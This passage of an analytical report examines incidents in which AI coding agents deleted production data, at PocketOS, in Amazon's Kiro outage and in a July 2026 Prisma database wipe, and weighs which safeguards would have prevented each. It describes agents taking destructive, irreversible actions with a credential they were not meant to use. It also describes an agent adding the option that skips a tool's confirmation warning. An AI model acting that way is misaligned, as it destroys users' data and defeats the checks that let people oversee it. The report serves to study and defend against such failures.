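Both are partly right about tokens. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. But Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and none of the tokens that Abdelwahab lists can be limited to one kind of action. A token limited to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. It concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

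Railway was right that the data still existed. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered it, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed this to ABC. Until the recovery, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

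The incident was a case of excess permission, because the token allowed far more than its purpose required. It was also partly a compromised approval, because Crane had stored the token where the agent could read it but never meant the agent to use it.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, although Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate. One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive "git commands", which change a project's recorded code, but the agent had sent a request to Railway. The rule's author clearly would not have wanted the database deleted, but the wording did not cover it. The rule was also only an instruction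 to the model, and no separate program enforced it.

### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that such tools got the same permissions as the person using them. The change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but none was required here.

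Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Neither account mentions lost customer data.

Both descriptions can be true, since the outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and Kiro's choice to make it. Amazon named the engineer's role as the cause, while the newspaper emphasised Kiro's choice. People argued in much the same way over whether to blame the AI model or the missing test for Moonwell's faulty price.

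Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. That is true of the permission, but it doesn't settle whether the agent made an outage more likely. The expected number of outages is

n × q × c,

where n is the number of tasks, q the share of them carried out with permission to delete a live environment, and c the chance that whoever has that permission wrongly uses it during a task. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks and q is 2%, so 200 tasks carry the risk. If engineers wrongly delete an environment once in 2,000 such tasks, the expected number of outages is 0.1. If agents do so once in 200, it is 1. Correcting the roles would prevent the outages in both cases, yet using agents would have made them ten times as likely.

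Those numbers are invented, and nobody has published Amazon's real ones. The company told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. We can't get c from benchmarks of unrequested actions either, because the rates they measure vary so much with the software around the model.

Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon tool had been involved in a second, earlier outage. Amazon first said that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can both be true if the second event affected a system other than AWS, but Amazon did not identify one in the reply.

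Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation about access controls, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon's internal postmortem could probably resolve more than either account. It isn't publicly known what the engineer asked Kiro to do. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but hasn't said whether it did so this time. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting the document was written for. That report is little evidence of what happened in December, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the company's summaries alone.

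### A live database in the field for a disposable one

In late July 2026, a developer was reworking some pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account.

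The site used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with a program's code. To work out what needs changing, older versions of Prisma first wipe a "shadow" database, which exists only for this purpose, and then replay the recorded history of changes in it. The agent started a comparison and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated history.

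All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two disappeared altogether because the outdated history did not include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

Prisma applied its usual rule to a false input, and excess permission made the mistake destructive. Writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) mainly blames tools. Prisma wiped the shadow database without asking, and the company could only warn users in its documentation not to enter the wrong address. Suppliers rarely blame their own products, but the article also promotes a new version that has no shadow database.

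The account depends on one person's Reddit post, though nobody seems to dispute it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports: that post and two websites describing the same event. One of the websites dates the loss to early August, after Antipov's article had already appeared.

### Which safeguard would have stopped the deletion

| | PocketOS | Kiro | July database |
|---|---|---|---|
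| Narrower permission | Yes, if limited to domains | Yes, by Amazon's account | Yes, if limited to a test copy |
| Confirmation by a person | Probably | Probably | Only if it covered comparisons |
| Delay before deletion | Yes | Unknown | Only if it covered tables |
| Person reading each command | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

The PocketOS incident is the clearest evidence for a delay. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even an hour's delay would have been enough to stop it. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to deletions requested by programs.

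It could have done so earlier. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, another customer had asked for help after deleting the wrong volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through this route was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

A delay protects only against the kind of deletion it covers. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), a customer had deleted a group of tables inside a database and hoped to recover the data as PocketOS had. Someone replied that this situation was different and lacked the same safeguards. The July loss also happened inside the database, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped.

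A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete it itself. Madden notes that when some database tools refuse a destructive command, the error message includes the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to finish its task can add that option. In one case Madden cites, a request to change one field ended with the loss of 87 tables. Crane suggests making people type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can also type the name, so only a message to someone outside the session would be a real check.

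The danger was also easier to see in some commands than in others. The PocketOS request contained the word "volumeDelete", which should have surprised anyone who had asked for a routine fix. But it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer who believed the agent was working in staging might have let it through. The July command, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to recognise the live database's address in one of the options. Antipov recommends confirmation for every "prisma migrate" command, which would at least have paused this one, whereas a check for obviously destructive words such as "drop" and "reset" would have missed it.

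Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro incident, so it evidently expects a second person to help. It has not published enough about the change for outsiders to judge whether a reviewer would have recognised the danger.

Narrower permissions would have worked in all three cases, but some would have been harder to grant than others. The July task included repairing the live database's structure, so read-only access would have blocked part of the work. The developer could instead have given the agent a test copy and applied the finished changes personally.

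Backups need access limits too, because they offer little protection against an agent whose credential can delete both them and the data. *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, by deepakness, quotes the owner of an online course platform who lost 2.5 years of students' submissions and the automated snapshots to one command.

### A deleted television season and the counting of incidents

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had "acted independently". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season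 of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that this denial did not rule out AI altogether.

Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survives, but the production company has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

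TV4 has a stake in how the story is perceived, but the claim against the agent comes from unnamed sources who gave no public details of its task or credential. The case therefore cannot serve as evidence about agent permissions, though someone compiling a list of agent incidents on the day of the first report might have included it.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The report usefully excludes thefts and hijacked agents, which need different safeguards. Like the totals for smart contract losses, its total doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

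Publicity also affects which incidents are included in such collections. ABC reported that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while the customer's deletion of the wrong volume eleven days earlier was discussed in a support thread. The Kiro incident became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. All three agents also destroyed something that people noticed was missing. If an agent read "reports/salaries.xlsx" when it shouldn't have, every file would still be in place, and the owner might never know there was an incident to report.
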